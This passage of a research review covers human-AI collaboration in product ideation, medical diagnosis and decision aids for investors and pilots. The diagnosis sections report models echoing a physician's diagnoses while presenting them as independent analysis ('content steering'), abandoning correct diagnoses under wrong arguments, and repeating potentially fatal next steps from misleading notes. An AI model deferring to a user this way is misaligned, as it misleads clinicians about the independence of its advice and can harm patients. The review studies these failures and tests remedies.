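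The gain in variety has some independent support. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements. In one, the model supplied ideas and the person wrote the answer. In the other, the person supplied ideas and the model wrote. The task was either to propose hypotheses for odd events, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one, or to write a story of three to five sentences around three given words. In both kinds of task, the answers were more diverse when people did the writing, even though the ideas had come from a single model. For hypotheses, they were also more diverse than the answers of people working without AI. Who writes the text therefore seems to affect variety more than who supplies the initial ideas.

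### Questions beat suggestions this time

The product experiment removes most of the doubt the car experiment left about whether question mode improves quality. The gain from question mode was significant at p < 0.001 in both the main analysis and the robustness check, and was about as large as the gain from the one-shot rewrite. Suggestion mode and open chat again brought no measurable improvement.

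The new data also show a clear gap between questions and suggestions, which the car experiment was too small to establish. The difference is 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45 standard deviations, roughly five times its standard error. Maier and colleagues had no hypothesis about this comparison, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the questions themselves caused the difference. Maier and colleagues had changed the question-mode prompt since the car experiment, adding instructions to be critical and to tell participants plainly when an idea was hard to understand or didn't seem feasible. Suggestion mode had no such instruction. If the model told the student that her box wouldn't fit in a small fridge, she got a useful objection along with the question. People in question mode also still chose among three ideas of their own. The experiment shows that question mode as a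 whole works better than suggestions for this task, but not which part of it is responsible.

Another task gave the opposite result. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) asked people to write mathematical problems and then revise them with a model's help. Some participants got guiding questions, and others got alternative formulations of their problem, which amounts to suggestion mode. Those who got formulations improved their problems more, most clearly in structural clarity and novelty, and those who got questions took longer. This may be because a maths problem can be badly posed in a way that a product idea can't, and a worked-out formulation repairs the fault directly. Sharmin and colleagues add that their results don't establish any difference in what people learned.

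### Diversity came out in a different order

Among the product ideas, suggestion mode ranked first, with open chat close behind. Question mode, which had tied with open chat for first among the car ideas, was far behind, at 0.65 standard deviations below suggestion mode.

Maier and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their discussion that questions broaden diversity and suggestions can constrain it. This held for the car ideas but not for the product ideas. They also write that the second experiment replicated all key findings. For diversity, that is true only if the key finding is that question-mode ideas are more varied than one-shot rewrites. Both experiments found this difference, although the effect fell from 0.76 in the first to 0.39 in the second.

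Ideas were clearly less diverse in question mode than in open chat, with a difference of −0.48. Maier and colleagues report p = 0.999 because they used a one-sided test of whether question mode produces more diverse ideas, which could not detect a difference in the opposite direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.001.

Their claim that the iterative condition avoided homogenization is also too strong. It rests on finding no significant difference in diversity between that condition and question mode, whose ideas were only moderately diverse in this experiment. The iterative ideas were much more alike than those from suggestion mode or open chat, and only slightly more varied than the one-shot rewrites.

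Suggestion mode did much better with products than with cars. Maier and colleagues propose that inventing a product forces people to find a genuine need first, after which suggestions inspire more than they restrict. A student who has had food stolen from a shared fridge knows her problem well and can judge each option against it. Few people have a similar problem with a parking sensor. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

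The high diversity of open chat may partly reflect ideas that didn't follow the task. Maier and colleagues point out that some participants may have strayed from it, and an idea that ignores the price limit or isn't a physical product will probably lie far from the average. Untidy writing could also raise the measured diversity. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* used a model to rephrase all 400 of its ideas to separate differences of topic from differences of wording. Rephrasing the product ideas in the same way would show how much of the variety in suggestion mode and open chat came from different products.

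There is also evidence that the variety seen in open chat can be genuine. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a study of creative writing, many people with a general-purpose AI tool revised its output heavily and used it in different ways. The tool at first made the writing more alike, but working back and forth with it substantially reduced this effect.

All these figures describe pools of ideas in which everyone used the same mode, whereas a real company might have a mixture. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the diversity of a mixed pool, where a share $x$ of people use the model and the rest work alone:

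$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{alone}} + x^2 D_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x)\,D_{\text{between}}$$

The three terms cover pairs of ideas written alone, pairs written with the model, and pairs with one of each. If the average difference is 0.6 among ideas written alone, 0.5 among ideas written with the model and 0.7 between the two groups, a half-and-half pool has a diversity of 0.625, higher than either group. In their data, diversity peaked at partial adoption in several arrangements, although they simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate groups. The arithmetic is the same for any two modes, so a company could give half its staff question mode and the other half suggestion mode and get a more varied pool than either mode would produce alone, provided the modes lead people to different kinds of product.

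### Ownership fell furthest when people picked

People again felt more ownership in question mode than with the one-shot rewrite or open chat. The largest effect was in the iterative condition, where people felt far less ownership than with the one-shot rewrite. The one-shot model developed the student's own idea for a fridge box, while the iterative model suggested replacing it with other products, so she had less reason to call the result hers.

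The paper is inconsistent about which gap is larger. In the main results, the gap is 1.33 between question mode and the iterative condition and 0.49 between question mode and the one-shot condition, but an appendix swaps the labels. The main results are almost certainly right. Details in the appendix imply that the larger gap comes from about 195 people and the smaller one from about 250, and only the one-shot group was big enough to bring a comparison to 250.

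Maier and colleagues also asked participants who had done more of the creative thinking, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The averages were nearly the same for the model-led and human-led conditions, at 40.0 for the one-shot rewrite and 40.3 for suggestion mode. In both, participants credited the human with slightly more than half of the thinking.

People's sense of ownership may depend on more than who wrote the words. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants wrote with ordinary ChatGPT, with chatbots that had deliberate obstacles, or alone. Every chatbot with obstacles raised ownership compared with ChatGPT, and writing alone raised it most. Participants said ownership depended on whose ideas, expression and thinking had shaped the answer, as well as on who typed it. A student who supplied the fridge box could reasonably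 claim much of the thinking even if the model wrote every sentence.

### Would students buy the products?

Maier and colleagues say in their discussion that the higher quality of ideas from question mode and the one-shot rewrite translated into higher intention to buy. Their figures support this for question mode, which averaged 2.51 against 2.34 for people without AI, but not for the one-shot rewrite, which averaged 2.24. The model-led condition that scored well was the iterative one, at 2.50, so they may have named the wrong condition. The 0.10 difference between the one-shot rewrite and no AI could easily be chance, and question mode's advantage over no AI is only borderline. Maier and colleagues present the whole analysis as exploratory.

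Even so, it is odd that students rated the one-shot ideas as better but were no keener to buy them. Part of the answer may be that the quality score includes originality. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a product's novelty had almost no relation to purchase intent (a correlation of −0.08). In the same study, GPT-4's own product ideas had a higher average purchase probability than the MBA students' ideas (46% to 49% against 40%), but having GPT-4 reword the students' ideas made no significant difference. The one-shot rewrite in the British experiment did more than reword, since the model had to make the idea more novel and useful. But it still had to work with the participant's product, which people might not want however well it was developed.

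In the two conditions with the highest intention to buy, question mode and the iterative condition, participants compared several complete ideas and chose one. They wrote the ideas themselves in question mode and got them from the model in the iterative condition. Suggestion mode and the one-shot rewrite, which scored lowest, had no such step. This pattern fits the suspicion from the car experiment that having several attempts matters as much as who makes them, but an experiment would have to vary the number of attempts separately to confirm it.

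A company that will build only the best idea can apply the earlier rule that the best of 100 ideas scores about $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. With the published averages and standard deviations for intention to buy, this gives:

| Condition | Average | Standard deviation | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mode | 2.51 | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Iterative model-led | 2.50 | 0.56 | 3.90 |
| No AI | 2.34 | 0.62 | 3.89 |
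| Open chat | 2.30 | 0.55 | 3.68 |
| Suggestion mode | 2.20 | 0.53 | 3.53 |
| One-shot model-led | 2.24 | 0.49 | 3.47 |

These are rough estimates, because some of the spread is noise in the ratings and the scores may not follow a bell curve. The differences among the top three are too small to be meaningful. People without AI do about as well as the best AI conditions because their ideas varied more in appeal. Suggestion mode does badly despite having the most diverse content, so a tool that produces very different product ideas won't necessarily produce an outstanding one.

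### Fixed modes and people who switch

Both experiments used text-based tasks and members of the general public, and neither followed participants over days or weeks. Maier and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend studies with experts and in real workplaces, for example with marketing staff whose campaigns could be judged by how many people buy.

Maier and colleagues also warn that a model's questions might get in the way in programming or problem-solving, where speed and correctness matter more than novelty, but they didn't test this. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of programmers, gives some reason to take the warning seriously. Code written with a model's help worked better than code written without it, though solutions to algorithmic tasks became more alike and participants had fewer creative moments. If a program only has to sort a list correctly,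 it does little harm for many programmers to write it the same way. However, the study compared help with no help, so it doesn't show whether a model that asked questions would have done worse than one that wrote the code.

Maier and colleagues didn't let participants switch modes either, but they suggest trying a combination in which the model asks questions first and offers suggestions later. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) presents a related design for pictures, called HAICo, which has one mode for generating broad ideas and another for refining them.

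People change who leads when they are free to choose. In *A Taxonomy of Human–MLLM Interaction in Early-Stage Sketch-Based Design Ideation* (2026), people designing objects with a model that handles both text and images moved between working alone, leading the model, letting it lead and developing an idea jointly. One participant asked for a dragon's head that could toast bread with its flame. The participant let the model decide the head's form in return for quick, detailed pictures, and concentrated on whether the result made sense.

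Observations like these can't show which mode works best, because people have reasons for switching. A designer may hand over to the model when she has run out of ideas, and a weak result would then make model-led work look worse than it is. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning people either to stay in a fixed mode or to switch freely, then comparing their finished work.

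## Medical diagnosis: who gives the first opinion

A medical case usually has a correct answer, unlike an idea for a product, so researchers can count the errors a doctor makes with a model's help and see how they depend on who gives the first opinion. In an AI-first workflow, the doctor sees the model's opinion before stating her own, while in a human-first workflow she states hers first.

In a hypothetical case, a man becomes short of breath two days after a long flight. Without the model, his doctor would suspect pneumonia, but he has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If the model suggests a clot before she has formed a view, she may accept it, but she might accept a wrong suggestion just as readily. If she first tells the model that she suspects pneumonia, it may focus on pneumonia too, and then neither of them would mention a clot.

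### Radiologists and the red triangle

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied the doctor's side of this problem. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An image-recognition system gave every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's output, and could then change their answers.

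Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once agreed with it on 91% of findings, and those who committed to an answer first agreed on 89%. The gap is small partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who ticked nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists accepted 71% of them when they saw the flags at once and 65% when they committed first (p = 0.07, where the researchers had chosen a threshold of 0.1).

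The 60% cut-off allows a sharper test of the triangle's effect, because a finding that the AI scored at 59% is almost as likely to be real as one that it scored at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Those who gave their own opinion first reported 25% and 40%. Fogliato and colleagues estimate the jump at the cut-off as 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second. The second group had made nearly all its decisions before any triangle appeared, so its jump probably reflects differences between the findings themselves. Subtracting that jump from the first group's leaves about 13 points as the effect of the triangle.

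Following the AI was often sensible, since it was more accurate (94%) than either group (91% and 90%). But the radiologists who saw its output immediately were also more likely to follow its mistakes. On findings where experts seldom disagree, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who committed to their own opinion first. This effect almost disappeared for critical findings, which need immediate care, perhaps because radiologists looked more carefully when a mistake could kill the animal. They accepted 67% of the AI's critical flags in one group and 65% in the other.

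Committing to a provisional reading first protected the radiologists' judgement so well that they made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 readings after seeing its output. These were about 5% of the readings on which they had disagreed with it. They called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when the AI failed to flag a critical finding that they had seen (9% against 22%). The provisional reading took no extra time on average, but with 19 people whose speeds varied widely, the study could easily have missed a difference. The radiologists worked from a single image without the animal's history, and no real treatment depended on their answers.

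In this study, the AI could influence the radiologists but not the reverse, because it read only the X-ray. A language model reads whatever the doctor types, including what she thinks is wrong with the patient, so her opinion can affect its answer.

### Seventy doctors and both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with a language model. The participants were 70 licensed US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. Each had an hour for up to six written cases, which were based on real patients and had never been published. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

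The model was a version of GPT-4 customised with a long set of instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case, read the model's five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, and wrote their answers. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first solved the case with conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis, and had to revise or keep what they had written.

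The model also combined the two opinions in a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it (the doctor, the AI or both), and a brief critique. AI-second doctors saw the table straight after the model's analysis, while AI-first doctors could ask for it. Both groups could then discuss the case with the model.

| Condition | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 146 | 75% |
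| AI-second | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract but 87% according to the results section. The 90% is probably a rounded median, since the discussion reports a median of 89.5%. By either figure, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.20).

Doctors who consulted the AI first and those who consulted it second both clearly outperformed doctors with conventional resources. The three-point gap between the AI-first and AI-second groups was not significant (p = 0.22), and the true difference could plausibly lie between 1.7 points in favour of AI-second and 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for AI-first. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points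 higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026), which affect the patient most directly, but this was one of several secondary comparisons and needs to be replicated.

The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second doctors' own answers before they saw the AI. Some of their gain of about seven points may therefore come from looking at the case a second time. A group that reviewed its answers without AI would have shown how much. The AI-first figure has a different weakness, since it compares one set of doctors with another.

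AI-second doctors used the model's opinion far more than the radiologists had. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Even the 14 doctors who typed only the required input to the model changed some of their answers. The design may explain the difference, because the AI-second doctors had to decide explicitly whether to keep each answer and could see the model's reasons, whereas the radiologists saw confidence scores for 33 findings and could move on without acting on any of them.

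An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases and scoring, and found no significant benefit to doctors from using ordinary GPT-4, even though the model alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their customised workflow. That is plausible, but their doctors also had more experience with AI (8% had never used a generative model, against 32% in the earlier trial), and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. The open-chat participants in the car experiment also benefited little from a capable model, perhaps because they lacked similar guidance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, also covers a trial on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Doctors in that trial scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and again doctors with the model did not reliably beat the model alone.

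All these cases were fully written up in advance. In a clinic, someone first has to gather the information by examining and questioning the patient, and some newer systems give that job to the model.

### One opinion that looks like two

Everett and colleagues wanted two independent opinions in the AI-second group, so they instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering anything the physician had written. But the researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the model's analyses often resembled the physicians' answers, so the team checked a sample of 29 cases from each group.

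In the AI-second cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. Some agreement is natural, because doctors and models learn the same medicine. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the model's lists from the AI-first group with answers the model had never seen, which AI-second doctors gave for the same case. All three diagnoses appeared in only 3% of these comparisons. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers planned this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covers only two of the six cases, but chance is unlikely to explain 14 complete overlaps in diagnoses against 1.

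The model listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the doctor's and still add two of its own. Repeating hers isn't an error in itself, but it makes their agreement uninformative. If she types "pneumonia" and the model repeats it, the synthesis table will record that both proposed it. She will then seem to have reason to feel more confident, although only one opinion exists.

A doctor can't easily notice when the model is echoing her own diagnosis. One participant in the AI-first group caught the model claiming that a patient had a fever when his temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. Anyone can check a temperature against the case description, but an echoed diagnosis contradicts nothing in the description and looks like confirmation, so the doctor has no obvious reason to question it.

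### Content steering

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use the term "content steering" for cases where a model takes diagnoses or next steps from the doctor that it would not have produced alone, and presents them as its own analysis.

Content steering is related to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not the users are right. If a doctor suggests pneumonia and a sycophantic model replies "You're right, this is pneumonia", she can see that it is agreeing with her. If the model instead puts pneumonia at the top of a numbered list headed "Independent analysis", she can't tell whether it would have done so without her suggestion.

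To measure the effect, Lopez and colleagues used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models. The variants of one model differ in how much reasoning it does before it answers. Each variant worked on each case 20 times in each of three conditions:

- The model saw the case alone.
- It saw the case and an expert's notes, with a list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one and a set of sensible next steps.
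- It saw the case and misleading notes. The researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make.

The model was again instructed to do its own analysis and not to mimic the doctor. Expert notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading notes lowered it by 5.4. All 21 variants improved significantly with expert notes, and 14 got significantly worse with misleading ones.

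The expert's notes always contained the correct diagnosis, so the nearly four-to-one ratio of good to harm in these figures may overstate how much a doctor's input helps the model. On its own, GPT-5 without extra reasoning included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time. Copying the expert's list word for word would have raised its score to 100%, a gain of 24.5 points without any medical reasoning. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this kind of copying from real improvement. Some real improvement is likely, since all 21 variants also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, and a model that copies a list still has to decide what to put at the top. But that decision is easier with a short list known to contain good candidates.

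For the patient, it matters whether anyone thinks of the right diagnosis. If the doctor lists it with frequency $q$, and the model lists it with frequency $m$ when she has missed it, then

$$\text{chance that at least one of them lists it} = q + (1-q)\,m$$

The 20-point gain doesn't count in this formula, because repeating a diagnosis the doctor already has doesn't increase their joint coverage, but the loss does count. Suppose the doctor lists the correct diagnosis in 60% of cases. If GPT-5 works alone and finds it 75.5% of the time, together they cover 90% of cases. Misleading notes lowered GPT-5's figure to 65.1%, which would reduce their joint coverage to 86%. This simple calculation assumes that the cases the doctor misses are no harder for the model than the others, and it leaves out any help the model gives in choosing among the diagnoses she has listed. But it shows that the model's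 independence is most useful when the doctor is wrong, which is also when her notes mislead it.

The misleading notes were artificial, so Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers that real doctors had written in Everett's trial. In 25 of the 92 answers they used, spread across five of the six cases, the doctor had missed the correct diagnosis. In three of those five cases, GPT-4o still listed the correct diagnosis every time. In the fourth, its rate fell from 100% when working alone to 78% after reading the doctors' answers. In the fifth, it fell from 90% to 2%. That last drop is based on only nine doctors' answers about one patient, so it shows that such failures can happen but is weak evidence of how often they do.

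### Conformist and dogmatic models

The average loss of 5.4 points hides large differences between models. Misleading notes cost GPT-4o 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro practically nothing.

Lopez and colleagues also tested how models respond to open disagreement. After the model picked a final diagnosis, a simulated doctor argued for a different one. The doctor argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one if the model was right.

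| Model | Change in listing the correct diagnosis after misleading notes (points) | Accepts a correct argument | Gives in to a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | −11.7 | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | −10.4 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 | 26–28% | 6–7% |

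GPT-4o and LLaMA changed their diagnoses in response to almost any argument. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time even when the alternative was one that no expert would have considered. Lopez and colleagues call such models conformist, and they use "dogmatic" for models that resist good arguments as well as bad ones. With reasoning, GPT-5 was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of valid corrections.

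These two faults mirror a person's over-reliance and under-reliance on advice, except that here the model receives the advice. Of the models in the table, GPT-5 without reasoning was best at telling good arguments from bad ones (86% against 46%), although it was easier to mislead than the versions with reasoning.

The way a doctor phrases her disagreement also matters, but the effect varies by model. GPT-5 without reasoning dropped a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the doctor gave reasons for the wrong one, and 17% when she merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, dropping the correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the doctor gave reasons and 74% when she gave none. A hospital would struggle to train its staff to phrase disagreement safely if the advice reversed with each change of model. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so their successors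 would need testing too.

### What reduced the steering

The simplest remedy the researchers tested was to put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the doctor's notes. Misleading notes then no longer lowered the share of answers with the correct diagnosis in any of the three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), and expert notes still helped. Telling the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors also restored the lost accuracy.

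Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask doctors to flag their uncertainty, but this would miss a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia. The software could instead automatically add a sentence to every case saying the doctor is uncertain, since this sentence did not measurably reduce the benefit of good notes. The statement would be false for some doctors, which is awkward for a medical tool, but perhaps better than trusting every doctor's confidence equally.

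Prompting was less effective at stopping models from repeating dangerous next steps. Clinicians had rated the potential harm of each misleading step, from mild to fatal. With the prompts, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs fell from 24% to 1% across the three models. But GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs without these prompts, and still repeated 37% to 52% with them, depending on the prompt.

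Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. On average across all 21 variants, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32% to 5%. This overstates the benefit for a doctor who asks only once, because the 32% includes steps that appeared in just one of the 20 answers, and she would have only a 1 in 20 chance of seeing each of those. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful next steps that the experts supplied. It helped much less with GPT-4o, which repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

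More reasoning helped GPT-5 and Qwen3 resist misleading notes, but it made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which were already fairly resistant. For conformist models, Lopez and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of getting the model's list of diagnoses before telling it anything about the doctor's. But if the doctor reads that list before forming an opinion, she is in the same position as the radiologists.

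### Does committing first keep a doctor independent?

Fogliato's radiologists almost never changed their minds once they had committed themselves. Two studies from 2026 suggest that they were unusual.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two workflows on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Both used PULSE, a system that combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. In the serial workflow, five junior specialists made a diagnosis, read PULSE's answer and then diagnosed the case again. In the concurrent workflow, three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors in training) had PULSE's answer from the start.

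| | Correct main diagnosis | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, junior specialists | 48–56% | 0.72–0.88 |
| Concurrent, junior specialists | 45–60% | 0.29–0.60 |
| Concurrent, residents | 49–62% | 0.39–0.75 |
| PULSE alone | 57% | – |

Accuracy was similar in the two workflows and far above the 35% that junior specialists averaged without help. But the doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's ended up closer to the AI than those who saw its answer from the start, the opposite of what happened with the radiologists.

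The doctors' experience and the difficulty of their cases may explain the difference. The radiologists were experienced and doing their normal work, and the AI was only slightly more accurate than they were. The junior specialists were diagnosing rare diseases and got about two-thirds of the cases wrong on their own, so they had good reason to defer to PULSE once they had seen its answer. Committing to an answer first seems to keep people independent when they are confident in their own judgement, but much less so when they have just struggled with a case.

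The comparison is also weak because it involves 11 doctors, with different people and different levels of training in each workflow. The type of correlation Huang and colleagues report suits yes-or-no data, so it probably measures whether the doctor and PULSE were right on the same cases. If so, a doctor and PULSE would count as agreeing even when they gave different wrong answers. The best resident got four more of the 82 cases right than PULSE did alone, which isn't enough to show that the concurrent workflow let doctors surpass the model.

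In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examine why doctors give up a first opinion. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physician saw a language model's reply with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that reply, and could then change the original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

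In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. She kept her correct answer in 65% of them, so committing first protected her to some degree. But the protection depended heavily on how she judged the citations. She kept her answer in 23 of 25 decisions when she judged that none supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing citations at random, so wrong answers with plausible sources may have been more tempting for other reasons. It was reasonable for physicians to be swayed by apparent support, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the rest. But relying on that support misled physicians in some cases where they had been right.

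### Keeping both opinions independent

Asking the doctor for her opinion first helps to keep it independent of the model's, but her opinion can then influence the model's. In Everett's trial, a written instruction telling the model to ignore the doctor's answers for the time being didn't prevent this. Software can instead record her answers and withhold them from the model.

For the man with the embolism, the procedure could run like this:

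1. The software sends the model his history and test results without the doctor's opinion. The model lists a clot first and pneumonia second, and the software stores this list out of sight.
2. The doctor writes down pneumonia, followed by heart failure.
3. The software shows both lists side by side and works out from the stored versions which diagnoses they share. "Both" then means that each side reached a diagnosis separately.
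4. The doctor keeps or revises each of her answers. If she rejects a dangerous diagnosis that the model ranked highly, such as the clot, she gives a reason or asks a colleague.
5. She can now discuss the case with the model. It may change its mind under her arguments, but the original list remains on the screen.

The fourth step addresses the radiologists' habit of ignoring the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest a similar step for critical findings, where a person who disagrees with a confident AI would give a written reason or bring in a second radiologist. They warn, though, that such hurdles can make people less willing to use the AI. The extra time may be modest. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion second took about a minute longer per case than those who saw it first, a difference that wasn't significant in the main analysis.

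None of these studies tested the full procedure, and its first step is harder than it looks because hospital records are full of earlier doctors' opinions. If the referral letter says "probable pneumonia", both the model and the doctor have read a diagnosis before giving their own. Software could remove stated diagnoses from the record, but it can't restore details that an earlier doctor left out. A doctor who suspected pneumonia might have recorded the patient's cough but not a recent flight.

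## Decision aids that recommend, extend a person's reasoning or ask questions

A doctor who must write down her diagnosis before seeing the model's forms an independent opinion, but she gets no help while forming it. Some decision aids (programs that help people choose but leave the choice to them) are designed to help at that stage by commenting on the person's reasoning, setting out evidence or asking questions. Several experiments have compared these designs with plain recommendations.

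### Two assistants for the same investor

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built two GPT-4o assistants for a simulated investment task. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors from the researchers' own networks, put together a portfolio from 31 exchange-traded funds (bundles of shares that trade like a single share). They invested on behalf of a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. They received $10,000 in each of three rounds. They worked without AI in the first round, then used one assistant in the second and the other in the third, in random order. They could consult each assistant only once.

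When participants pressed a button, RecommendAI named funds to buy, keep or sell. For one participant, it recommended a global clean-energy fund, among others, because they were willing to take some risks and the world was moving towards renewable energy.

ExtendAI required participants to write down what they planned to trade and why, then returned their text with its comments in bold between the sentences. One participant wanted to put $2,000 into a technology fund "because of the AI boom". ExtendAI commented that a few large companies dominated the fund, which could make its price more volatile, and advised him to consider balancing it with other sectors or regions. Reicherts and colleagues had instructed it to avoid recommending specific funds.

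RecommendAI is model-led and ExtendAI is human-led, though ExtendAI fits neither suggestion mode nor question mode, because it only comments on the person's plan.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the round | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Workload (0–100) | 53 | 57 |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Got new insights from it | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
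| Found it helpful | 15 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, mainly because it made portfolios more international. The evidence for this is thin, because the assistants differed by 0.7 countries with standard deviations of 4 to 6 countries, so chance could easily explain the gap. RecommendAI also did slightly better at spreading the money across sectors. The researchers ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory.

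The difference in time is much clearer, as ExtendAI took twice as long, and participants spent 8.4 of its 17.5 minutes writing their rationale. The extra thinking had some visible effects. One participant planned to buy only one of two health-related funds until he read ExtendAI's feedback that they had different focuses and he could hold both. But others complained that they got comments on their own flawed plans when they wanted new ideas, which RecommendAI was more likely to provide.

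With RecommendAI, 18 people felt confident in their decisions, but only 9 were satisfied when they saw how their portfolios had done after two fictional years. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that this gap may be a form of over-reliance. It could also reflect bad luck, since the researchers invented the price movements and a sensible ten-year portfolio can lose value over two years.

One participant who used ExtendAI admitted that he had looked for sentences that confirmed his strategy, and another warned that such confirmation could make her overconfident. Participants with detailed plans tended to gain least from ExtendAI's comments, partly because some of the plans were already good and partly because the participants had become attached to them. This kind of assistant therefore seems most useful to someone who has a rough plan and hasn't yet settled on it.

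Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Reicherts and colleagues infer that some users welcome ready-made recommendations while others want to stay involved. Another possible explanation is that participants tended to prefer the assistant they used first. According to the paper's list of participants, 15 of the 21 did so (8 of the 11 who started with RecommendAI and 7 of the 10 who started with ExtendAI). If order made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the pattern may be a coincidence. Even so, a company shouldn't assume from this study that half its staff have a lasting preference for one design.

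### Backward and forward reasoning in the cockpit

One investor said of using RecommendAI, "I first look into the recommendations. Then I decide for myself". This is backward reasoning, which starts from a proposed answer and checks it, whereas forward reasoning starts from the situation and works towards an answer.

Suppose a pilot is an hour from Hamburg when the airport loses power and closes. If her tablet recommends Hanover, she can reason backwards by checking its runway and weather and whether she has enough fuel, then accept because everything looks fine. If she reasons forwards, she starts from Hamburg's closure. Every other plane bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, many of them will choose Hanover, and it may run out of space. She could have thought of this while checking the recommendation, but checking Hanover's runway and weather would not have prompted her to consider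 the other planes.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave this problem to 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. They drew on a real incident in which diverted planes had filled Hanover. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet program, and all versions showed a table of nearby airports:

- The recommendation version marked up to three airports once an emergency had begun.
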